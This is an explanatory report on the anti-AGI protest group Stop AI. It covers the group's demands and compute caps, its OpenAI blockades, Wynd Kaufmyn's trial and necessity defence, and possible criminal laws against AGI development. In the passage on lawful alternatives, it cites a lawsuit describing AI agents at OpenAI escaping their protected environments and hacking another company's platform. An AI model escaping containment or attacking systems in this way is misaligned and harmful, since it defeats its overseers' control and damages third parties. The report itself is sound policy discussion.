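# Stop AI's demand to outlaw AGI development and prosecute AI executives

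## What Stop AI asks for, and whether it asks for prosecutions

Stop AI is a protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants governments to ban artificial general intelligence permanently and close OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its members have blocked OpenAI's doors in protest. Sam Kirchner, who had worked as an electrical technician and a delivery driver, and Guido Reichstadter, a jeweler with a degree in physics and mathematics, founded the group in 2024. It grew out of an informal "No AGI" hashtag on social media, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. They had met through PauseAI, a network that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma set up in 2023 to campaign for a halt in training the most powerful AI models. PauseAI requires its members to obey the law, but Kirchner and Reichstadter wanted to break it openly, and Holly Elmore, who runs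 the separate American organization PauseAI US, says she "kicked them out" (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

Stop AI has always been small. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, an article by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, repeats a count of four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers. Most of the strongest language about crime came from the group's two founders, neither of whom still belongs to it. Stop AI stated in April 2026 that it had removed both of them in 2025, but Morgan (2026), who interviewed one of them, Reichstadter, writes that he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes. Five co-leaders now run the group.

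Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. OpenAI's charter defines it more commercially, as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI that far exceeds all human intelligence. Stop AI expects ASI to follow soon after AGI, because an AI that can do AI research could improve its own design.

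### The seven demands

Stop AI sets out its aims most fully in the "Stop AI Proposal", which it wrote in August 2024 and edited in February 2025. The proposal contains seven demands to governments.

The first and by far the largest demand is that governments make AI companies shut down everything connected with creating general-purpose models, destroy the models that exist, and permanently ban new ones. Stop AI counts a model as general-purpose if it is at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The group chose that level because GPT-4 could handle tasks nobody had specifically programmed it to do, an ability that might in principle extend to AI research. Almost no other model met the definition when GPT-4 was new, but at the end of 2026 it covers the flagship chatbot of every major developer and many free models that people run on their own computers. Destroying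 those free models would require reaching copies on private hard drives all over the world, and the proposal has no plan for that.

Stop AI also wants governments to disband any company devoted solely to general-purpose AI. A company with other business would lose only the division that does this work. The group wants authorities to track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and to cut off the supply to any company that tries to build a general-purpose model.

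Stop AI wants a new US federal agency to protect the public from AI. Its members could not profit from AI, and they would need enough expertise to judge new developments without a company's help. Those are ordinary safeguards against conflicts of interest and industry capture. More oddly, every member would also have to believe already that controlling an AGI is impossible. An agency staffed this way could never find that the danger had passed, so the condition would keep the ban in place. Nobody inside the agency would be in a position to notice if the group's central premise were wrong.

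The fifth demand seeks to ban several present-day harms. A profession could vote to keep an AI tool out of its work to preserve jobs. Governments would forbid AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and destroy all that exists. The group cites deepfakes, scams, non-consensual pornography, election fakery and the use of copyrighted work in training. Governments would also forbid AI in mass surveillance and censorship, the open release of large models, and the use of AI wherever biased training data makes it do more harm than good; the group's example is insurance claims. The last two demands are that AI never infringe the rights to vote, assemble and speak, and that governments heed polls in which most Americans favored slowing AI or preventing superintelligence.

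Every sanction in this document involves the state closing, dissolving, destroying or withholding something. Stop AI does not name any offence that a developer could commit, or any penalty for one.

The group's later texts are shorter and keep only the core demands. In an April press release, Stop AI (2025) demanded a permanent ban on AGI and the shutdown of all projects working towards it, including OpenAI's. It also attacked the basic-income ideas of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whom it did not trust to share out the proceeds of AGI. The July release by Stop AI (2025) repeats the demands word for word. In its self-description on X, quoted in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, the group asked the US government to close OpenAI and every other company building AGI. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports the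 same demands from the protest.

By January 2026, Stop AI's stated target had changed. The pinned message on the Bluesky account of Stop AI (2026) called for "a permanent global ban on the development of artificial super intelligence" and did not mention AGI. A ban on superintelligence alone would be a much narrower law. It would leave GPT-4 and its successors legal, and perhaps AGI too, whereas the proposal would have governments destroy them all. Morgan, writing a month later, still gives the aim as an international ban on both AGI and superintelligence. The new wording may reflect a change of emphasis more than of policy, but the group's messages are too short to show which.

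### Two limits on computing power

To make its first demand enforceable, Stop AI proposes two compute caps, which are legal limits on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The caps are measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. One cap is ten trillion times as high as the other.

The upper cap is 10^25 FLOP, roughly what the group believes it took to train GPT-4. Stop AI wants governments to immediately destroy any neural network above that cap. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. Techdirt notes that tens of current models exceed the cap.

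There is a good rule of thumb for checking such numbers. Running one example through a simple network takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × examples.

For a language model, each example is a token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the upper cap. Models of this size now beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. The proposal's upper cap would allow them, but its definition of "general-purpose" would make them illegal. Stop AI writes that better algorithms will make the 10^25 figure obsolete, and it proposes the lower cap to address this.

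The lower cap is 10^12 FLOP for anything that uses a neural network. Stop AI justifies the number by comparing it with the "80 teraFLOPs" it attributes to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. This comparison confuses a total with a speed. The cap allows one trillion operations over the whole of training, which Watson, at 80 trillion operations per second, would perform in an eightieth of a second.

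How little that is becomes clear from the standard beginner's exercise in machine learning, a program that reads handwritten digits. The usual training set has 60,000 images. Take a simple network with one million parameters and go through the images three times:

6 × 1,000,000 × 60,000 × 3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP.

The lower cap would ban this digit-reading network. A student's laptop does this amount of arithmetic in seconds. A network a tenth of the size would be allowed and would still read most digits correctly, but speech recognition, machine translation and software that looks for tumors in scans are all far above the cap.

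Stop AI answers "Not necessarily" to the question of whether it wants to ban all AI, and it expected the lower cap to permit "some innovation of domain-specific AI tools". The cap's numerical limit would ban nearly every neural network in practical use, though the group may not have intended this. It did accept serious disruption, since it proposes to phase out systems above the lower cap and writes that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction".

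### The argument that nobody can prove AGI safe

Stop AI argues that extinction is irreversible, so whoever risks it must first demonstrate that their technology is absolutely safe. The group says no experiment can show that an AI smarter than all of humanity will stay safe forever, so nobody should ever build one. In both 2025 press releases, it adds that industry leaders admit the danger, quoting Altman's remark that the worst case is "lights out for all of us". It concludes that OpenAI is "knowingly risking everyone's lives".

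No finite series of experiments can show that AGI will be safe forever, but the same is true of everything else, including dams and vaccines, and people build dams anyway. The argument for a ban therefore depends on the demand for absolute safety. A defender can answer that engineers learn from a failed dam, while nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. That is a strong reason to hold AGI to a far stricter standard than dams, but not to require certainty. If the standard is a very low probability of disaster, the ban should end when somebody meets it.

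Remmelt Ellen, one of Stop AI's organizers, writes in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that people should not develop AGI without a sound model of its long-term effects, or at least a guarantee that the risk stays below "some reasonably tiny % threshold". Taken alone, that describes a conditional prohibition, which would lapse once the condition was met. To justify a permanent ban, Stop AI must also argue that no such guarantee will ever be possible, as Ellen does.

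Ellen argues, roughly, that complex machinery interacting with the world eventually fails. An AGI that replaced human workers and maintained itself would keep failing in unforeseen ways, and any control system could catch only so many of those failures. The AGI's parts would also be copied with small variations, and the variants that were better at getting reproduced would become more common. These parts would need conditions that kill people, such as extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals. Ellen concludes that the machines would drift towards creating conditions in which humans cannot live, whatever goals their designers gave them. He puts the eventual risk of extinction above 99%.

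This argument depends on whether the yearly risk of a fatal failure falls, and how fast. If the risk stays at 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving *t* years is 0.999^*t*, which drops below 1% after about 4,600 years, and Ellen is right that time alone makes a fatal failure almost certain. But suppose the risk starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 1% of itself each year as people and machines learn to correct errors. The risks over all future years then add up to only about 0.1, and the chance of surviving forever is about 90%.

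A reader pressed this point in a LessWrong comment on Remmelt Ellen's *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. The reader objected that semiconductor factories are full of automated systems, yet humans and machines notice and fix errors there before they pile up and kill everyone. Ellen replied that factories stay tolerable to humans because they need human workers, who would stop coming if too many died. An AGI that could do every job needed for its own upkeep would not have that constraint, leaving only deliberate control mechanisms. This reply shows why existing industry is a poor guide. But the dispute is over whether deliberate control could suffice, and Ellen gives no estimate of a failure rate that would support a figure of 99%. He himself calls the press release's jump from "no way to prove" safety to near-certain extinction "a reasoning leap".

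Another gap is that Stop AI's argument concerns an AI smarter than all of humanity, while its demand covers GPT-4. Stop AI connects the two by arguing that general models could begin to automate AI research, and the proposal cites evidence that by early 2025 AI systems matched the median human expert on some research tasks. That evidence is a reason for concern about future models, but a weaker reason for destroying older ones.

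The group also cites expert opinion, claiming in both press releases that 2,778 published AI researchers estimated a 19% chance that building AGI would cause human extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues that it cites, does report 19% as the average answer to one question. That question asked how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is broader than extinction and does not mention AGI. Only some of the 2,778 received it. The median answer was 10%, so a minority with very high estimates raised the average considerably, and other versions of the question had a median of 5%. The result is still alarming, because half the researchers who answered the question put the risk of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more.

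Stop AI has been careless with such numbers before. Its October 2024 release gave a range of 14–30%. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* explains that a colleague had taken the ends of that range from two surveys, the second of which was small and had a self-selection problem. Altman has said that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" but produce great companies first. Ellen calls that line a joke, but the 2025 releases present it as a plain statement.

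### Calls for punishment, and accusations

Stop AI has consistently said that it wants to outlaw AGI development, but that does not necessarily mean making it a crime. Governments ban many things through licences, fines and court orders without putting anyone on trial, and the sanctions in the "Stop AI Proposal" are of this milder kind.

Two statements go further. One is in a different version of the proposal, which the group has since deleted. As Techdirt quotes it, violations of the 10^25 cap "will be punishable by life in prison". This explicitly calls for a new criminal offence, with about the heaviest sentence short of execution. The offence is poorly drafted, though. It does not specify whether the engineer, the executive or the owner of the machines would go to prison. The quoted cap also applies to neural networks "on any computer above 10^25 FLOPS", which, taken literally, refers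 to the computer's speed, and no computer is that fast. The quotation is undated, so it is unclear whether Stop AI dropped the penalty before writing the surviving text or added it later.

The other is a remark by Kirchner on the podcast *For Humanity* on October 14, 2024. According to Techdirt, he wanted to find an aggressive prosecutor willing to charge OpenAI executives with the "attempted murder of eight billion people", which would be a charge under existing homicide law. In the same remark he said, "What I want to do is get on the news." The podcast's host removed the episode after Kirchner went missing in November 2025.

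Both statements are known through one article by Weiss-Blatt, a long-standing critic of the group. She writes that she kept a copy of the podcast video, and the quotations are specific enough that there is little reason to doubt them. But a deleted sentence and a co-founder's remark are weak evidence that Stop AI, as an organization, campaigns to have AI executives prosecuted. No such demand appears in either 2025 press release, the surviving proposal, or the pinned message of January 2026, and no formal demand by the group for prosecutions has come to light elsewhere.

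The record contains many accusations. The Daily Beast's *Billionaire AI Overlord Ambushed Onstage* quotes a November 2025 post on X in which the group said its blockades were meant to hinder the company's "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". The same month, in a notice to the press before his trial, Kirchner equated letting OpenAI develop superintelligence with allowing the murder of people he loved. Both statements use the vocabulary of criminal law to justify the defendants' conduct, but neither contains a request for prosecutors to act.

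Reichstadter's best-known phrase is even further from being a Stop AI demand. He wrote of a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race" at the end of a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic, another AI company, in autumn 2025. By Morgan's account, he had already left the group. During the strike he demanded that Anthropic's managers and staff stop their work and help repair the harm. In an earlier comment, from September 2024, he wrote that if AGI developers were treated with precaution in proportion to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head". That comment describes killing rather than prosecution, and Stop AI's own statements reject violence. Ellen's complaint that OpenAI was "illegally" turning itself from a non-profit into a company is a separate matter of corporate law that would apply to a firm in any industry.

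Stop AI formally asked for a criminal investigation once, into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had publicly accused the company of training its models on copyrighted material. Balaji died in November 2024, and the police and San Francisco's medical examiner found that he had killed himself. On the event page for a protest on February 22, 2025, called "Justice For Suchir!", Stop AI (2025) asserted that he had been "killed". It objected that the police had reached their conclusion 40 minutes after arriving, and cited an investigator, hired by Balaji's parents, who thought the examination of the scene inadequate. The group demanded a full FBI investigation and federal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and repeated its usual demands to shut down OpenAI and ban AGI. It named no suspect in Balaji's death and did not ask for charges against anyone at OpenAI.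 Three members were arrested at OpenAI's doors on the day of the protest, and the San Francisco District Attorney later successfully prosecuted one participant, Wynd Kaufmyn.

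## The blockades of OpenAI and the necessity defence in court

Stop AI intended from the start to end up in court. In October 2024 it announced that members would sit in front of OpenAI's gate at 575 Florida Street, San Francisco, at noon on October 21. They would let the police arrest them and return after each release, until a judge kept them in jail to await trial. At trial they would plead necessity, the defence that they had broken the law to prevent a greater and imminent harm.

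Ellen, who explained the plan, expected an acquittal to give the group "legal freedom" to keep blocking the entrances. But an acquittal decides only one case. The police could have arrested the same people at the same gate a day later, and another judge could have refused to let them plead necessity. Only appeal courts make rulings that other courts must follow, and prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal, so Stop AI would have had to lose at trial and then win on appeal to get a ruling that protected later blockades. At most, an acquittal might have made prosecutors hesitate to bring similar charges.

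### From the gate to the courthouse

The group blocked OpenAI's doors repeatedly between October 2024 and February 2025, and the police arrested several members. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that some already faced charges from 2024 when they went to the company's headquarters on Third Street on February 22, 2025. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they were going to lock the doors, calling it an "act of civil disobedience". Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" and locked the front door with a steel chain through its handles. He, Kaufmyn and others then sat in front of it. Stop AI had said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest, according to the Bay Area television station KTVU, but the police arrested three.

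The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) gives the prosecution's account of what followed. OpenAI called 911. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and the officers cited them and cut the chain.

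KQED notes that the offices were closed on February 22, a Saturday, so few employees can have wanted to get in. This is awkward for a defence that depends on preventing harm. The chain held the doors shut, and the protesters sat in front. Some later reports describe the blockade differently. Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, writes that three members chained themselves to the doors to stop employees from going to work.

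Reichstadter's next protest, a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco in September 2025, broke no law. He demanded that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, either stop its work or explain himself in person. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes an earlier two-week hunger strike he held over climate change outside the Miami-Dade County mayor's office in 2022. Within days of the start of the San Francisco strike, two men began their own outside Google DeepMind in London without having arranged it with him, Wilkins reports in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*. Michaël Trazzi fainted and stopped on the advice of two doctors, while Denys Sheremet continued, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). Amodei never responded to Reichstadter, who stopped after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down".

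In November 2025 a member of the defendants' legal team served Sam Altman with a subpoena to testify while he was on stage with the basketball coach Steve Kerr at a San Francisco theater. Reichstadter wanted Altman to confirm under oath that he was knowingly endangering humanity. Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena. On November 21 Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the judge who would preside over the trial. She also issued a warrant for Kirchner, who had failed to appear and went missing around the same time. The court quashed the subpoena in December.

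The court also postponed the trial, to December 5 and then to January 29, 2026. On December 4 the police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI again, for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away. He had announced the protest on X the day before. The next day the jail was holding him without bond, which had been the goal of the 2024 plan.

### What the defence requires

California judges explain necessity to juries with a standard text, known as CALCRIM 3403. The burden is on the defendant, who must show that each of these six things is more likely true than not:

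1. The defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to someone.
2. The defendant had no adequate legal alternative.
3. The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. The defendant actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person in the same circumstances would have believed so too.
6. The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

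A judge who finds too little evidence for any one of them can keep the defence from the jury altogether.

The blockaders can meet two of the defence's six requirements fairly easily. They had not built the AI systems they feared, so they did not contribute to the emergency. The chain also created far less danger than the human extinction they described. Locking a building's front door could trap a guard or a cleaner in a fire, but the police cut the chain the same day.

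The emergency is much harder to show. Typical cases involve harm that is about to happen, such as a fire, or an attack that a prisoner escapes from jail to avoid. Kaufmyn told reporters that she and her co-defendants saw a "credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". Even if a jury accepted that estimate, one to three years is a long time for an emergency. The best reply is that the last chance to prevent the harm may come long before the harm itself. Reichstadter made this point in December 2025, when he wrote that nobody knew which day would be the last chance to stop the race to superintelligence. But the same reasoning would justify a blockade on any day while the uncertainty lasted, and courts use the emergency requirement to rule that out.

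Ellen instead wanted to get around the problem by basing the defence on harms that AI was already causing, such as disinformation and deepfakes, as well as the risk of extinction. These harms are present, but they are far less grave than extinction, and it is hard to see how chaining an office door shut would prevent any of them.

The prosecution could argue that the defendants had a legal alternative, which was to protest on the sidewalk a few feet away. Stop AI can fairly answer that they needed an alternative way to prevent extinction, not just to protest. They could have lobbied, campaigned or sued, but none of that had stopped OpenAI. This part of the defence depends mainly on whether a lawful method that will probably fail still counts as "adequate", and courts have mostly decided that it does.

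Lawful options have also increased since then. In October 2026 demonstrators rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide protest for a freeze on AI development (KQED, *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026). In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the San Francisco Superior Court, the same court that tried Kaufmyn. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) describes their aim as a freeze on the most advanced AI. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) opens with an incident from July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments inside OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. Someone who chained the doors today could therefore point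 to a more concrete emergency than Kaufmyn could in February 2025, but would also have to explain why the lawsuit was not enough.

The instruction requires the defendants to have believed that *this act* was necessary to prevent the harm. Few people would doubt that they believed in the danger, but the group's own statements weaken the claim that they thought the blockade was necessary to prevent it. Ellen had described a small blockade as a way to be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and raise public attention, and thought that stopping AI would take many communities working together. The three defendants told KQED that they were going to trial to raise awareness. Publicity may well be a sensible way to reduce the risk in the long run, but it works by persuading other people to act.

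The same problem weakens the defendants' claim that their belief was reasonable. An expert can convince a jury that fearing advanced AI is reasonable, and many researchers do fear it, but the jury must also find that a reasonable person would have thought it necessary to lock the office on a Saturday, when it was closed.

### Obstructing a lawful business

The necessity defence also faces the obstacle that OpenAI was breaking no law by trying to build AGI. Courts have been reluctant to treat a lawful activity as a harm that people may commit crimes to prevent. The two cases most relevant to Stop AI both date from 1991, and neither matches its situation exactly.

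In *People v. Garziano*, a California appeal court ruled that demonstrators at an abortion clinic could not plead necessity, because the defence is not available to people who interfere with another person's exercise of a constitutional right. The ruling does not cover interference with lawful activity in general, and nobody has established a constitutional right to develop AGI, so *Garziano* did not require Kaufmyn's judge to refuse the defence.

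*United States v. Schoon* has broader reasoning but less authority. It was decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court whose rulings on federal defences do not bind California judges. About thirty people had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, where they chanted, splashed fake blood and obstructed the office's work to protest against US aid to El Salvador. The court distinguished direct civil disobedience, in which people break the law they object to or stop it from being carried out in a particular case, from indirect civil disobedience, in which they break some other law to make their point. It held that necessity is never a defence for the indirect kind. It reasoned that a lawfully adopted government policy is not a legally recognised harm, and that a protest in a tax office cannot end such a policy without a decision by Congress. It also held that people always have a legal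 alternative in petitioning Congress, even when Congress is unlikely to listen.

Most of this applies to the blockades of OpenAI. Kaufmyn had no objection to the law of trespass, and locking the building could stop AGI only by moving the public or the government to act. She came close to making the Ninth Circuit's argument herself after her conviction, when she explained that Stop AI was turning its attention to City Hall because the legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". A group that physically prevented a company from switching on a particular dangerous system would have a better case, though it would need to know which system it was and when the company would switch it on.

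The lawfulness of the activity being blocked is a serious obstacle to a necessity defence, but it does not rule out the defence in every court. In 2021 the Washington Supreme Court allowed George Taylor, a pastor who had blocked lawfully operating coal and oil trains in Spokane to protest against climate change, to argue necessity to a jury. Taylor had offered evidence that his earlier lawful efforts had failed, and the court thought a jury should decide whether he had any reasonable alternative left.

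A law against AGI development would remove much of the difficulty of arguing necessity, because the blockaders could say that the legislature itself had recognized the harm they were trying to prevent. It might also undermine some of the charges directly, since California's offences of interfering with a business and of trespassing with intent to interfere both apply to a *lawful* business. Reichstadter told the crowd at OpenAI's door that "this is not a legitimate business", or words very close to it, and under a ban that moral point would become a legal one. However, a company that also sells a legal chatbot would still be running a partly lawful business.

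If AGI development were banned, prosecutors could argue that protesters had a legal alternative to a blockade, because anyone who knew of an illegal AGI project could report it to the police. The necessity defence would be strongest if a government banned AGI development and then refused to enforce the ban.

### Kaufmyn's trial

Only one of the three defendants, Wynd Kaufmyn, has stood trial. She is a retired teacher who taught engineering and computer science at City College of San Francisco for some 40 years. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity and hoped to subpoena Altman a second time. Kaufmyn guessed that the trial would last about ten days if the judge allowed the defence, and less if he did not. She faced up to a year in jail.

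The San Francisco District Attorney announced on June 9, 2026 that a jury had found Kaufmyn guilty of four misdemeanors: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. Despite its name, the last offence also covers anyone who stays at an unlawful assembly after the police order people to leave, and the prosecutor's own account describes people sitting in front of a door.

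One of the four convictions seems to have been thrown out. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* quotes Mishaan as saying that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues". Begert may have relied on the statute's exemption for constitutionally protected activity. Several later reports still list the charge among her convictions.

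The evidence suggests but does not establish that the judge let the jury consider necessity. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about advanced AI, testified as a defence expert. His testimony would have had little relevance to whether Kaufmyn sat in front of a door, so the judge must have been willing to hear at least part of the argument about danger. However, a judge can hear an expert and still not let the jury consider the defence. ynet's Hebrew article *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) reports that the jury was not convinced that her fears justified breaking the law, but it draws on other outlets' coverage. Neither the District Attorney nor Gazetteer SF mentions an instruction on necessity.

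How to read the verdict depends on whether the jurors had the instruction. If they did, they heard a leading expert on AI risk and still decided that the blockade was unjustified. If they did not, they had almost no choice but to convict, because Kaufmyn admitted what she had done.

Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She entered San Francisco County Jail on August 14. Some outlets give her term as 14 days, and others, such as International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity': First Person Jailed for Anti-AI Protest* (2026), as seven. The sentence was 14 days, but she could expect to serve seven because, as Mishaan explained, each day in custody counts as two. California gives most county prisoners this credit. Al Bawaba's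 *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) instead attributes the difference to time already served, which is probably a mistake. Officers only cited the protesters in February 2025, so there would be little or no earlier custody to deduct.

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins took the verdict as a rejection of the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". She did not identify anyone the protest had endangered. Her office's better point is that the police offered the group a lawful place to protest within a few feet of the door.

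Kaufmyn thinks the law has jailed the wrong person. Russell's testimony had led her to expect a different verdict, and she said the outcome made her "disappointed in humans". Speaking from jail on August 19 in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she said AI companies were racing towards systems that might kill everyone, and also blamed AI for surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. Before the trial she told reporters that she was willing to accept the consequences and cared mainly about "getting the message out".

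No appeal against her conviction was known by December 2026. Mishaan announced a challenge only to the stay-away order. Without an appeal, the case will produce no ruling on whether necessity can ever excuse a blockade of an AI company.

There is also no report of a verdict, plea or dismissal for the other two defendants. Reichstadter was out of jail when Kaufmyn's trial opened, and spoke at her press conference on the steps of City Hall. Gazetteer SF described him as still affiliated with Stop AI, although the group had said two months earlier that it had removed him. Kirchner was still missing, and there is no sign that the court has withdrawn the warrant for his arrest.

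## How AGI development could be made a crime, and who else proposes it

San Francisco prosecutors have charged people who chained OpenAI's doors, but no AI executives have been charged. Kirchner's idea of prosecuting executives for attempted murder would fail because in California that crime requires an intent to kill. An executive who builds something dangerous and hopes it turns out well does not have that intent, however great the danger.

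### What prosecutors could charge today

Some people who followed the Stop AI cases have suggested reckless endangerment instead, which punishes someone for putting others in danger even if nobody gets hurt. Only some places have a general offence of this kind. Federal law has none, and California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has only narrow versions, such as endangering a child.

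Many other states do have a general offence. New York's felony version carries up to seven years in prison and requires a "grave risk of death" and "depraved indifference to human life". Its misdemeanor version requires only a substantial risk of serious injury. In Texas and Tennessee the danger must be imminent, which would probably rule out a charge over future AGI. The blockaders struggle to show an emergency for the same reason.

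Most states take their definition of recklessness from the Model Penal Code, a template that American legal scholars published in 1962. A reckless person consciously disregards a "substantial and unjustifiable risk", in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Prosecutors often find it hard to show that a defendant knew of the risk, but it would be easy here because Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a public statement in 2023 that AI poses a risk of extinction.

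No statute sets a numerical threshold for a "substantial" risk. In *People v. Hall* (2000), which concerned a skier who killed a man in a collision at Vail, the Colorado Supreme Court held that a risk can be substantial even if death is unlikely, and that the size of the possible harm matters as well as its probability. By that reasoning, the median researcher's estimate of a 5–10% chance of extinction or something comparable would be more than enough to count as substantial.

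However, a jury would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the risk is real, and experts disagree about that. Executives could also argue that their existing models can't cause extinction, and that the danger depends on systems nobody has built yet. Pennsylvania's courts have held that pointing an unloaded gun at someone is not reckless endangerment, because it causes fear but no actual danger. A prosecutor would have to identify a particular act, such as one training run, that had already put people in danger.

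Prosecutors would also have to show that the risk was "unjustifiable". The defendants would point to medical and economic benefits, their spending on safety, and competitors who would go ahead anyway. I would not expect a jury to find that work the government itself buys is a gross departure from law-abiding behavior. Terrorism law is no more promising. The federal definition of domestic terrorism covers "acts dangerous to human life", but only if they already break a criminal law and appear intended for purposes such as intimidating the public.

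### What a new offence would have to settle

To punish AGI development, a legislature would therefore need a new law, and would first have to decide what act to forbid. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues against defining AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction, because regulators have to act before the harm occurs. The essay recommends banning concrete precursors, as nuclear treaties do, with thresholds precise enough that companies cannot argue their way around them.

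The precursor could be a capability, such as being able to design a better AI. That is close to what people actually fear, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Computing power is easier to check in advance. A high-end AI chip from 2023 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. To reach Stop AI's upper cap of 10^25 operations, a company with 10,000 such chips would need

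10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds,

or 29 days. That many chips fill a data center and use as much electricity as a small town, so investigators would have purchase records and power bills as evidence. But an agency would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved. Congress can allow this even for a criminal law: the Attorney General can temporarily add drugs to the list of banned substances, and the Supreme Court upheld that power in 1991.

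The lawyer's essay also calls for strict liability, so prosecutors would not have to prove what the developer knew or intended. Strict liability would suit a fine better than a long prison sentence. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required proof that a man knew his rifle could fire automatically, partly because the offence carried up to ten years in prison. Congress can remove that requirement if it does so clearly, but developers could then go to prison for an honest mistake about what their model could do.

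A law against AGI development would also have to settle who in the company goes to prison. The engineer who starts a training run may have little say over it, and the chief executive may never have touched the code. US law addresses this problem with the responsible corporate officer doctrine. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, over a rat infestation in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so, but not that he had taken part in it. Park could have defended himself by showing that he had been powerless to prevent it.

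His fine was $250. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg producers after a salmonella outbreak, though they said they had not known their eggs were contaminated. These are misdemeanor cases under food law, and the doctrine does not automatically extend to every new crime. Congress could write it into an AI law, as it did in the Clean Water Act, but I doubt courts would accept decades in prison for an executive who knew nothing. The heads of AI companies would rarely be in that position, since they approve their largest training runs themselves.

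A new law against AGI development could not send anyone to prison for having trained GPT-4, because the Constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass ex post facto laws, which punish acts that were legal when people committed them. But an executive who kept a banned model after the law took effect would be committing a new offence, because keeping a model is a continuing act. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court let Georgia enforce a ban on possessing alcohol against a man who had bought his supply legally before the ban.

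### The Sanders–Casar bill

The most detailed attempt to write such a law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI.

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or subjugate humanity. The first definition is close to what most people, including OpenAI, call AGI, and far below an AI that surpasses all of humanity. Which systems it covers depends on whether "human" means an ordinary person or a leading expert in each field. If it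 means an ordinary person, a prosecutor could argue that the best models of late 2026 already qualify.

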